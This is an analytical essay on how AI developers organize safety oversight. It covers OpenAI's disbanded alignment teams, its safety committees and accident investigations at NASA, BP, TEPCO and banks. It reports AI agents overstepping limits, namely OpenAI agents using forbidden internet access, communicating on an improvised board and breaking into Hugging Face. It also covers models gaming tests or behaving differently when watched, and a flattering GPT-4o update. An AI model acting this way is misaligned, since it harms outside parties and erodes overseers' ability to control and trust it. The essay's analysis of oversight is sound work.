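A research team usually has to ask for test results that an oversight body could require people to hand over, so it needs its colleagues' goodwill even more. If Larkfield's head of alignment tells a company meeting that the Heron team is reckless, Heron's engineers may stop inviting her researchers to the informal sessions where they puzzle over strange training logs. The engineers would break no rule by doing this, but her researchers would only learn about the strange behavior four months later, from the published report on the model.

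This is the risk that best supports moving alignment researchers into other teams. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* considers the case for folding Superalignment's researchers into OpenAI's wider research arm instead of keeping them "cloistered", but also says critics had good reason to be skeptical. A researcher who sits with the people training the model will hear about problems early.

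There is little sign that this kind of resentment harmed Superalignment, though. The complaints Kahn reported were about executives refusing to give the team chips, and moving researchers to other desks would not have gotten it more. Some resentment is also unavoidable, since a researcher who finds a serious flaw in a colleague's model will annoy that colleague however politely she reports it.

### Influence that leaves with its owner

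Superalignment's influence seems to have depended heavily on Sutskever, who lost his influence in a dispute about something else. After Leike resigned too, John Schulman, another cofounder, took over the research on risks from more powerful models, according to Gizmodo (2024). He had also left by August. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, that the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 during the year. This is one person's estimate, made after he had left the company. He described the departures as people "individually giving up".

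A leader with a strong personal reputation can attract good researchers and win arguments that no written procedure covers. Sutskever's standing probably helped get the 20% promise announced. But a company that wants the work to continue has to use some of that standing to secure commitments while the leader is still there. OpenAI could have promised a fixed number of chips each quarter until July 2027, named an executive to supply them, and required the board's approval for any cut. Even a successor with no influence inside the company could then have pointed to a missed delivery.

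Ball worries about a leader with too much authority, but the way Superalignment ended suggests that its two leaders had too little written authority. With a guaranteed budget, neither would have needed to be powerful to get the research done.

### Blame for results outside his control

A company may also hold an alignment leader responsible for a result that depends mostly on other people. Sutskever and Leike publicly accepted a four-year goal that, by their own definition, required evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers they had solved the problem. They didn't control how many chips they got or whether other teams contributed. If they had stayed until 2027 and missed the goal, OpenAI could easily have said its alignment team had failed, and few people would have asked about the requests executives had refused.

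The leader of such a team has few ways to object. He can complain privately, as Leike apparently did for some time, or resign and complain publicly, which he can do only once. Complaining publicly could also be expensive at OpenAI, because Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticized it. Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause and would change it.

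Research leaders should still bear some responsibility for their results. They choose their goals knowing that research is uncertain, and a weak team could blame every disappointing result on a lack of chips. Larkfield could judge its head of alignment by the quality of her research and the honesty of her reports, and keep a record of what she asked for and what she got.

### A research team and an oversight body

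Several of these risks come from treating a research team as an oversight body, or from letting one person lead both. The two groups do different work and need different things from the company.

| | Research team | Oversight body |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Discover how to make models safe | Judge whether a particular model is safe enough to train, use or release |
| Reporting line | Usually to the head of research | To the chief executive or the board, separately from the people whose work it reviews |
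| Source of authority | Good results and its leaders' reputation | Written rules that make other teams submit their work |
| Needs most | Computing power and time | Information and independence |
| When its head leaves | The research may change direction or stop | A successor takes over under the same rules |

Superalignment was a research team, as the reader who commented on Ball's essay pointed out. But Sutskever, one of its leaders, also sat on the board, which oversaw the chief executive responsible for the company's budgets. When that arrangement went wrong, the team's research suffered because of a decision that had little to do with it.

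The table also helps distinguish the two things Leike wanted, which were more computing power and a "safety-first" company. OpenAI could have given him more computing power by changing a research budget, without giving him authority over other teams. To become "safety-first" in a way outsiders could check, it would have needed an oversight body to apply the standard, but nothing Leike wrote requires that he lead that body.

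The last row of the table overstates the advantages of oversight bodies. Rules outlast the person who applies them only if the company promptly appoints a successor. Larkfield also shouldn't separate its reviewers from its researchers so thoroughly that the reviewers stop learning from them, since researchers will often be the first to know that a test no longer works. A researcher could join the reviewers for six months, without control over the alignment budget during that time, and then return to research.

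### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser, announced the closure and his own resignation in a message that The Obsolete Newsletter reproduced. He wanted to publish more freely than OpenAI allowed. He also said his advice was meant for executives and the board, and he had already told them much of what he thought the company needed to do. The economic researchers, who had recently been part of AGI Readiness, moved under OpenAI's chief economist, and the remaining members joined various other teams.

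Rosie Campbell, a member of AGI Readiness, testified in May 2026 that the team had worked on the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and had worried especially about a few companies controlling too much of the technology. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the team's members could look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but that Campbell left because she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. Some former members of Superalignment moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, according to Goldman. Reassigning people therefore preserved only some of the teams' work, and an announcement that a company is "integrating" a team doesn't show how much of its work will continue.

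Brundage arranged for some of his team's projects to go to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was then building. Altman had announced Achiam's appointment on 25 September 2024. In early 2026, OpenAI closed Mission Alignment too, moved the team's seven employees to other teams, and made Achiam its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

All three teams closed at about the time their heads left or changed jobs, which fits the worry that a team loses its influence when its leader leaves. Plans to close the teams could also have prompted the heads to move, since a leader who learns of such a plan has a good reason to look for another job.

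Accounts differ on what Mission Alignment did. Platformer describes a team that promoted OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a team that worked to make the company's AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The second description would make Mission Alignment an alignment research team and a direct successor to Superalignment.

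Platformer's version is more likely to be right about most of the team's work. The projects Brundage handed over came from a team that advised on policy and preparedness, and seven people would be a very small alignment research group for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it had a separate Alignment team with its own leader. The name probably caused some of the confusion. Superalignment tried to align AI models with people's intentions, while Mission Alignment seems to have tried to keep the company aligned with its mission. Outsiders can infer very little from Mission Alignment's closure about how much alignment research OpenAI was doing.

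## What accidents and bank failures show about separate safety groups

OpenAI's teams closed too soon to show how years of separation affect safety staff. NASA, BP, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) and the large banks have had safety or risk departments for decades, and investigators examined several of them after disasters. Ball draws on four such investigations in his Hyperdimensional essay. He writes that safety teams had raised concerns about the faults that destroyed the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, but managers ignored those concerns, partly because they saw safety as a box to check. He also writes that the safety teams involved in Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima had come to take too narrow a view.

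He is partly right about the narrowness, but he is wrong about who gave the warnings on the shuttles. Both shuttle investigations also recommended making safety staff more independent of the engineers' managers.

### Challenger's silent safety staff

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued on a teleconference that it was too cold to launch, but their own managers overruled them.

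The warning before the Challenger launch came from people who worked on the rocket. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, was surprised that no witness in many hours of testimony had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the prelaunch teleconference, and the team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative.

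NASA had very few safety staff. Its chief engineer was in charge of safety for the whole agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%, which together made about a third of one full-time job. After NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, the agency's safety offices shrank while the number of flights grew.

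NASA's safety staff also worked for the people they were supposed to check. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the head of science and engineering, who oversaw hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for launch.

Dependence doesn't explain everything that went wrong, though. Only one of the first nine flights showed O-ring trouble in the type of joint that later failed, but more than half of the next sixteen did. Marshall's quality director admitted afterwards that his staff had the data and never put it together. In 1983, the safety director at the Johnson Space Center himself submitted a change that ended the duty to report flight safety problems to the shuttle program's managers, because he wanted to streamline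 the system. A more independent safety director could have made the same mistake.

NASA even had a way to stop launches. After a 1985 flight damaged an O-ring far more than engineers had predicted, Marshall placed a "launch constraint" on the next six flights, meaning the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. The booster project's manager then waived the constraint for flight after flight, and Marshall never told the program's senior managers that it existed.

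The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office at NASA's headquarters, independent of the programs, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. It also wanted a panel of people close to the daily work of flying the shuttle. NASA previously had a crew safety panel of engineers, project managers and astronauts. It met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, then faded away, and NASA merged what was left into another group when the panel's chairman retired.

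### Columbia and the practice of buying safety

Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of the damage, and the program's managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the team then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have provided the evidence.

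The engineers resorted to a computer model called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. They took 40 minutes to present their analysis to the engineers supporting the mission, but the managers in charge heard a three-minute version. Safety staff belonged to both the assessment team and the management team and could have spoken up in either, but the board found that they were largely silent.

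This is nearly the reverse of Ball's account. Engineers raised the concern, and the safety staff in the room didn't support them.

The board blamed the silence on money and information. Each program at NASA decided how much safety work to "buy" from the safety organization at a NASA center, so the managers under review paid the reviewers' wages. The safety staff could also do little analysis of their own, so in meetings they could either approve the engineers' work or argue against people who almost always knew more. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior is in a similar position but has formal authority, which these reviewers lacked. One official at Johnson held four roles across the center, the program and headquarters, and before each launch headquarters expected him to independently assess activities that included his own.

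The Columbia accident also weakens the case for relying on everyone's vigilance. In its first briefings to the accident investigation board, NASA described a culture in which any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. NASA's policy made program managers responsible for safety and let them organize it as they liked. The board concluded that the briefings did not match reality, and that managers at times disregarded employees who called a safety "time out".

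One of the board's findings does support Ball. The specialists in system safety, who study how a whole vehicle can fail, worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on the design. NASA's safety staff depended on the program for their pay, and some were also too far from its engineers to be useful. Moving them into the program would have fixed their isolation but made their financial dependence worse.

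### Who may waive the rules

The board proposed an independent technical authority, a group of engineers outside the shuttle program who would control its technical requirements. Most importantly, only this group could grant waivers, which allowed the shuttle to fly without meeting a requirement. For example, NASA had a rule that the fuel tank must not shed debris that could hit the shuttle. When foam came off anyway, a manager with a launch date to meet usually decided whether to fix the tank or fly with the problem. NASA listed 4,222 hazards in its most serious category, in which a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

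The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. This mattered because NASA's problem database included a foam strike only if somebody had declared it an "in-flight anomaly", so a string of strikes that managers regarded as routine maintenance looked like a few isolated events. The authority would set the technical standards, run the system for reporting hazards, analyze how risks in different parts of the shuttle combined, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for the schedule or the budget. Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as explaining that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

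This would have differed from the kind of safety department Ball criticizes. The board took the idea partly from Naval Reactors, which runs the nuclear propulsion of the US Navy's ships. There, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, rather than a separate office that only watches. (The board separately recommended that NASA's headquarters safety office command the shuttle's safety staff and have its own budget.) Ball and the board agree that engineers should be responsible for safety, but they disagree about whether those engineers should answer to the manager who wants to launch.

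The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited strong safety records at organizations that work this way. Naval Reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, had helped keep the failure rate of the launches it verified to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These are comparisons rather than experiments, so other differences could explain the results. The Air Force may have bought more reliable rockets or been more willing to delay launches, and either would lower its failure rate even without independent checks.

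### What NASA did with the advice

NASA had only partly followed this kind of advice after the Challenger accident. It set up the headquarters safety office but, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports, withheld the "direct authority" that the Rogers Commission had recommended. The space centers kept their own safety organizations, and the programs still provided much of the funding for them. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, criticized this in 1990, but NASA still didn't centralize the funding. By 2003 the headquarters office, which was meant to run safety, only gave policy and advice.

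After the Columbia accident, NASA's follow-up study accepted in its chapter *Organizational Structure* that the agency's safety and engineering organizations lacked authority and independence. NASA then created a technical authority under its chief engineer, who gave selected senior engineers a warrant to make decisions about particular systems. In 2006 it replaced the warrants with a line of authority through the engineering departments of its centers, which moved the authority closer to the work but also closer to center directors who had other goals.

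That June, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned more of the foam on the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch. He reasoned that NASA might lose the shuttle to foam damage but not the crew, who could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, but that doesn't prove he was right, because shuttles had survived many foam strikes before Columbia. The two officials had objected formally and openly, which nobody did in 1986 or 2003, but they still had no power to stop the administrator from launching.

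### BP's refinery and its well

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had set targets to cut the refinery's budget by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. According to the Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, the company measured and rewarded personal safety (preventing slips, sprains and similar injuries) but paid much less attention to process safety (keeping dangerous materials under control). Claims Journal (2007) quotes the head of the federal agency that investigated as saying that BP's executives and board either never got the process safety audits or failed to respond to them.

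Ball's complaint about narrow safety work and Dekker's warning about counting small injuries both fit BP well. BP boasted in 2009 that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% in ten years. But BP had no powerful central safety department that could have caused this narrowness. The company's review panel, led by former secretary of state James Baker, blamed a "decentralized management system and entrepreneurial culture" that gave refinery managers wide discretion without making clear who was accountable for process safety, as CBS News reported. Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion* points out that headquarters closely oversaw each site's financial performance but left the site to manage the risk of an explosion.

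Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, centers his explanation of both BP disasters on this. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, which he wrote with Monteiro and Frutuoso e Melo, explains that an engineer at a BP site reported to the manager responsible for that site's production and costs. If the engineer proposed a safer method, the manager immediately weighed it against the cost and could reject it before any senior engineer elsewhere had heard of it. BP's central experts wrote guidelines but didn't check how the sites applied them. Hopkins argues that this arrangement lowered the quality of the engineering decisions behind the blowout of BP's Macondo well in April 2010, which killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

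The official investigation doesn't settle whether he is right. The Oil Spill Commission found "a failure of management" at BP and at its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, according to the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011). People on the rig often made critical decisions without understanding how much depended on those decisions or how they combined. But the Belfer Center's *How BP Commission Dropped Ball* criticizes the Commission for never examining BP's global organization or what its board did. BP's structure also can't explain everything, since Halliburton's cement for the well had repeatedly failed the contractor's own laboratory tests, and its managers let the job go ahead without first making sure that the cement was stable.

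### Two sites and a missing pump

Monteiro and colleagues also studied an unnamed oil company in 2016 and 2017. Two of its production facilities each lost a backup pump from a safety system. This left one facility with one pump and the other with two, the minimum each needed, so one more pump failure would have disabled the system at either facility.

The staff at the first facility decided that losing the backup changed the risk, so they analyzed it and paid for an expensive temporary supply in case the remaining pump failed. The staff at the second facility filled in the form, decided nothing had changed because two pumps were still working, and kept operating for almost two months. The company's central safety experts had no part in either decision. A government inspector noticed the difference and shut the second facility down.

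The company's safety managers reported to the head of their local unit and had only a "dotted line" to headquarters. They could ask headquarters for advice and ignore it. Staff who disliked one expert's advice sometimes asked another. Meanwhile, the company had reorganized human resources so that local HR managers reported to headquarters.

The study can show how decentralization leads to bad decisions, but not how often, because the researchers chose a highly decentralized company and looked for examples of harm. A centralized company would have its own failures, such as a distant expert taking three weeks to approve an urgent repair.

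### The function BP created

Five months after the blowout, BP announced a new Safety and Operational Risk function that would set common standards, audit every operation and have authority to intervene in all of BP's technical activities (BP, *Dudley sets up new safety and risk unit and signals sweeping changes*, 2010). Its head would report to the chief executive. Its experts would be based in the operating units, where they would see the work every day without depending on the local manager for their jobs.

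BP had also appointed a safety chief after Texas City. A spokesman said the new role was stronger because its representatives in each business unit could step in when they thought practices fell short of BP's standards (Claims Journal, 2010). This arrangement is close to the combined model. At the same time, BP promised to review how it rewarded managers, which Holmstrom and Milgrom would probably have considered at least as important.

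The new function's effectiveness is hard to judge. BP has not had another disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, but such disasters are so rare that it might not have had one even without the new function. A fire at a refinery BP ran near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers in 2022.

### Fukushima's two failures

In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The commission that Japan's parliament appointed to investigate called the accident a man-made disaster and put much of the blame outside the company. The nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the commission accused the government, the regulator and TEPCO of collusion. Reorganizing TEPCO could not have made the regulator independent, so this part of the case has little bearing on Ball's argument.

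Monteiro and colleagues quote the commission's finding that a severe nuclear accident never appeared on TEPCO's list of risks. TEPCO explained that it didn't record this risk in its central risk meetings because the department at the plant was supposed to deal with nuclear safety. As a result, the people responsible for risks across the whole company weren't considering a severe nuclear accident, which later nearly destroyed the company.

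In 2008, staff in TEPCO's nuclear division received a calculation that a tsunami at the site could exceed 15 meters, when the plant was ready for less than 6. The division's executives asked for more study instead of building defenses. Responsibility for safety had stayed with the division that ran the reactors and would have had to pay for a sea wall, though Ball may well be right that TEPCO also cared too much about satisfying its regulator. After the accident, TEPCO set up an internal unit to monitor and advise the nuclear division and report directly to the board.

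### Banks with strong and weak risk officers

Accident investigators study only organizations that had accidents. If ten other oil companies were as decentralized as BP but never had a disaster, no commission would have written about them. Studies of banks avoid this problem by comparing banks that did badly in the 2007–2008 financial crisis with banks that did better.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored just over 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee was experienced and met often. Pay is a fair clue to whether traders have to take a chief risk officer seriously.

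They measured danger by "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk during it, along with fewer bad loans and better returns. The link between higher scores and lower tail risk also held from 1995 to 2010.

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid compared American banks' share returns and return on equity during the crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better, or at least lost less, than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results.

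These findings favor a separate safety group, but they may arise only because careful banks are more likely to appoint strong risk officers. Suppose risk officers have no effect, and that 10% of 50 careful banks and 30% of 50 reckless ones fail in a crisis. If 40 of the careful banks and 10 of the reckless ones have a strong risk officer, 14% of the banks with one would fail, compared with 26% of the banks without one.

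| | Careful banks | Reckless banks | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong risk officer | 40 | 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 14% |
| Weak or no risk officer | 10 | 40 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 26% |

A researcher who saw only the last column would think that strong risk officers nearly halve the failure rate.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by following the same banks over many years, so that each bank's lasting traits would cancel out. That helps, but it can't rule out the effect of a new, more cautious chief executive who both promotes the risk officer and sells the riskiest loans. The bias can also run the other way. A bank that plans to take more risk, or has just had a scare, might hire a strong risk officer because it needs one, and the studies would then understate how much good the officer does.

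Both studies also measure what happened to banks and their shareholders. An AI developer could do very well for its shareholders while a model it released helped criminals attack hospitals. A safety group that protects the public might therefore look useless or even harmful by these measures.

HBOS, a British bank that needed rescuing in 2008, had a second line on paper, but the chief executive could remove its head. The averages don't show this. Paul Moore, the bank's head of regulatory risk, told Parliament in 2009 that the chief executive had dismissed him after he warned the board about the bank's sales culture. HBOS replaced him with a sales manager. The bank denied that it had punished him for his warnings, and an accounting firm it hired agreed.

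### How much carries over to AI

NASA's O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas, and whenever gas got past one, someone could compare the damage with a written requirement. Much of an independent technical authority's power comes from being able to refuse to waive requirements like that. Larkfield has a rule about how many hacking tasks Heron may complete before it needs extra safeguards. It probably has no comparable rule about how often Heron may mislead the people testing it, since nobody knows how to measure that well or what rate would be safe. A technical authority at Larkfield would therefore spend much of its time arguing about what the rules should be, and the engineers who trained Heron might have better arguments.

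The power to decide what counts as an anomaly may carry over better. If Heron rewrites a test, an engineer with a deadline can easily call it a quirk and fix that one test. If five teams dismiss such events this way in a month, Larkfield has the same problem NASA had with its foam. A central group could require every such event to be logged in one list, even before anyone understands the cause.

AI developers do have an advantage in testing. NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times before Challenger's last flight, while Larkfield can run Heron through the same situation 10,000 times in an afternoon. But a model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that doesn't arise when testing shuttle foam. Each new model may also behave differently from the last, so a good record with Heron is weaker evidence of its successor's safety than a long run of safe voyages is of a submarine reactor's.

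The lesson about dependence applies most directly to evaluators. If the team that wants to launch Heron pays for the evaluators' computing power, that team is buying safety much as the shuttle program did. If the evaluators' promotions depend on the head of research, they are in the same position as Marshall's quality staff. Larkfield could change both arrangements without learning more about how AI models fail.

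Alignment researchers are a harder case than NASA's inspectors, who seldom had to judge something with a method they had invented and would like to see succeed. An alignment researcher may have to do that if Larkfield asks her whether Heron is safe to release.

The company could also lose such people's knowledge if it moves them into a separate office. Columbia's last flight was the first on which Boeing's engineers in Houston used the Crater model without guidance from the more experienced team in California, because Boeing had moved the work and few of the experienced engineers were willing to move with it. The Houston engineers misread the results. AI evaluators who leave the research teams could fall behind too, probably faster, since training methods change every few months. Naval Reactors reduces this risk by regularly sending key headquarters staff to work in the field. It also keeps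 its director for at least eight years.

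## Whether OpenAI's central safety bodies have been able to stop the company

After both space shuttle accidents, investigators wanted safety staff who didn't work for the managers with a launch date to meet. OpenAI's safety oversight is partly independent in this way. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is part of management, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release, is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. In 2026 OpenAI held back one model, twice paused training on its most capable models, and discovered that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

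### The chain of decisions on paper

The SAG makes a few decisions itself, such as approving the company's threat models, which describe how an AI system could cause severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The threat models shape what evaluators test for and how capable a system must be to count as dangerous. But when an AI model is ready for release, the SAG can only recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the SSC oversees that decision.

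The *Preparedness Framework* also sets thresholds that are supposed to trigger action whatever anyone recommends. A model is at the "High" level if, for example, it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model would reach the next level, "Critical", for self-improvement if it let OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so its rule was to halt further development until it had. Under a rule like that, people argue about whether a model has reached the threshold, which is partly a matter of judgment.

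The SSC's power to halt releases comes from the terms of OpenAI's restructuring. Completed in October 2025, the restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring. One concession lets the SSC require the company to reduce a risk, by halting a release if necessary. Another requires the corporation's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when making decisions about safety and security. That should help a director who wants to vote for an expensive delay, because shareholders will find it harder to accuse her of neglecting her duty to them.

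The agreements also refer to a contract that gives the SSC a right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained which actions it covers. It clearly covers releases, but outsiders can't tell whether the SSC could order engineers to stop a training run or an internal test, where the worst problems of 2026 began.

A second set of rules, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, followed in May 2026 to meet California's SB 53 and the European code. Its section on responsibility assigns duties to companies rather than people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee risk for EU purposes, is responsible for complying with the European code. The section does not identify who decides on a release, which is set out in an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*.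 The European code is much more specific about which executives do what. But the published document is only a summary of OpenAI's European safety framework, and the full text may name those people.

The two frameworks also differ in legal force. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company chose as its framework under SB 53. Not For Private Gain points out that several of OpenAI's strongest promises appear only in the *Preparedness Framework*, including halting development at the Critical level, having the SAG judge whether safeguards are sufficient, and working with outside testers. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly covers models the company has released, and in it OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts.

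This is what one would expect if lawyers worry about a binding promise to stop. When announcing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) described the old one as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Both sides may be right, because a company can fully intend to keep a promise and still prefer not to be exposed to fines if it fails.

OpenAI promised to review its *Preparedness Framework* at least once a year, but the version in use in September 2026 dated from April 2025. That version predates the restructuring, so it leaves out the SSC's power to halt a release. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

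### Two earlier tests

Before the SSC existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve their most capable models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, so the board had no chance to use its formal power to object.

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers objected that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, felt slightly odd. That impression was hard to defend against good automated test results and a trial in which users seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days and later admitted that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

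### Two delays that the SSC requested

Altman was a member of the SSC when OpenAI created it in May 2024. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

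Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC has affected releases. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or why the committee wanted them. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. A chief executive might well agree to a three-day delay so that evaluators could repeat a test, even if the committee had no power. It would be much stronger evidence of the committee's power if executives gave way to a request for a six-week delay before a flagship launch.

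The requests for information may matter more than the two formal delays. They suggest that the committee reads the material closely enough to notice what is missing, and that releases wait for its review. If someone keeps it informed, such a committee can influence decisions without issuing an order.

### Safety and research under one leader

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under Mia Glaese, a research executive. Ball's reasons for welcoming the end of Superalignment would also support this merger, because the people who train a model and the people who check it now work for the same person.

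The danger is that one executive can now settle a disagreement between research and safety quickly, without anyone above her knowing about it. Suppose the evaluators want three more weeks and the training team wants to move on. If the two teams reported to different executives, their disagreement would reach the chief executive, and perhaps the SSC. The European code's suggested arrangement keeps the executive who monitors risk out of research for this reason.

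People also disagree about whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which tested models for dangerous abilities. In May 2026 OpenAI still listed the heads of Preparedness and safety systems among the people who could propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The head of safety systems announced in July that he was leaving. By September Saachi Jain held that job, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. At least one of the senior safety posts therefore still existed after the merger.

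Who sets the evaluators' deadlines and decides on their promotions matters more for the SAG than whether the team keeps its name. A committee can't do much with a capabilities report if the people who wrote it had two days to run the tests and work for the person who wants to launch. NASA's quality staff at Marshall were in a similar position before the Challenger accident.

### Who knew about the agents, and who could have stopped them

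Some OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before anyone stopped the tests that led to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Did not get the significance across to the leaders who handled the July incident |
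| 27 June | Staff responding to suspicious activity | The activity came from a cybersecurity evaluation | Advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
| 5 July | Leaders of the security response | An internal server had crashed and had security holes | Had the server repaired, after which the evaluations resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Someone had broken into its systems | Announced the attack |
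| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators | OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face | Notified Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public the next day |

More than seven weeks passed between the first signs and the decision to stop. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone asked for a stop in that time and was refused. When the security staff understood that something was badly wrong, they started shutting down the runs the same day. OpenAI therefore had people who could stop the work, but none of them had put together the evidence from May, June and July.

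A central safety group is the obvious place to do that. OpenAI had two, but its account of the incident doesn't mention either in connection with these decisions. One likely reason is that a release review begins with reports on a model the company wants to deploy, and the model that led the attack was only for internal research. Giving the SAG a veto would not have helped if nobody told it what the agents were doing.

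The decision on 27 June is more troubling than the missed signs in May, because the responders had connected the activity to a particular evaluation and still saw no need to stop it. They may have become used to such incidents, much as NASA's managers grew used to falling foam. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

The July restart matters as much as the failure to stop. The security team fixed the server, revoked some access and let the evaluations continue. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, before anyone had worked out why they were cooperating or what they might do next. Whoever approves a restart needs to ask about the cause as well as the damage. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.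 The promise suggests that its staff didn't know some of this in July.

OpenAI also admits that the automated monitors it used on many of its training runs were not running on these evaluations. It calculates that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the system knowing how this incident unfolded, so it may do worse on the next one. A day's warning is also much less than the seven weeks the first signs could have given.

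The July merger can't have caused the incident, since the first unauthorized messages date from 12 May. At most, the merger affected how well the company responded later.

### What the SSC knew

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the SSC would oversee the review of the incident. This is a sensible job for the committee, but also the easiest to give it, because the harm has already happened and nobody has to delay anything. It is not public whether anyone had told the SSC about the agents before then.

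On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 of them publicly. If that is right, the SSC either knew about dozens of incidents that the public didn't, or was unaware of much of what it was supposed to oversee.

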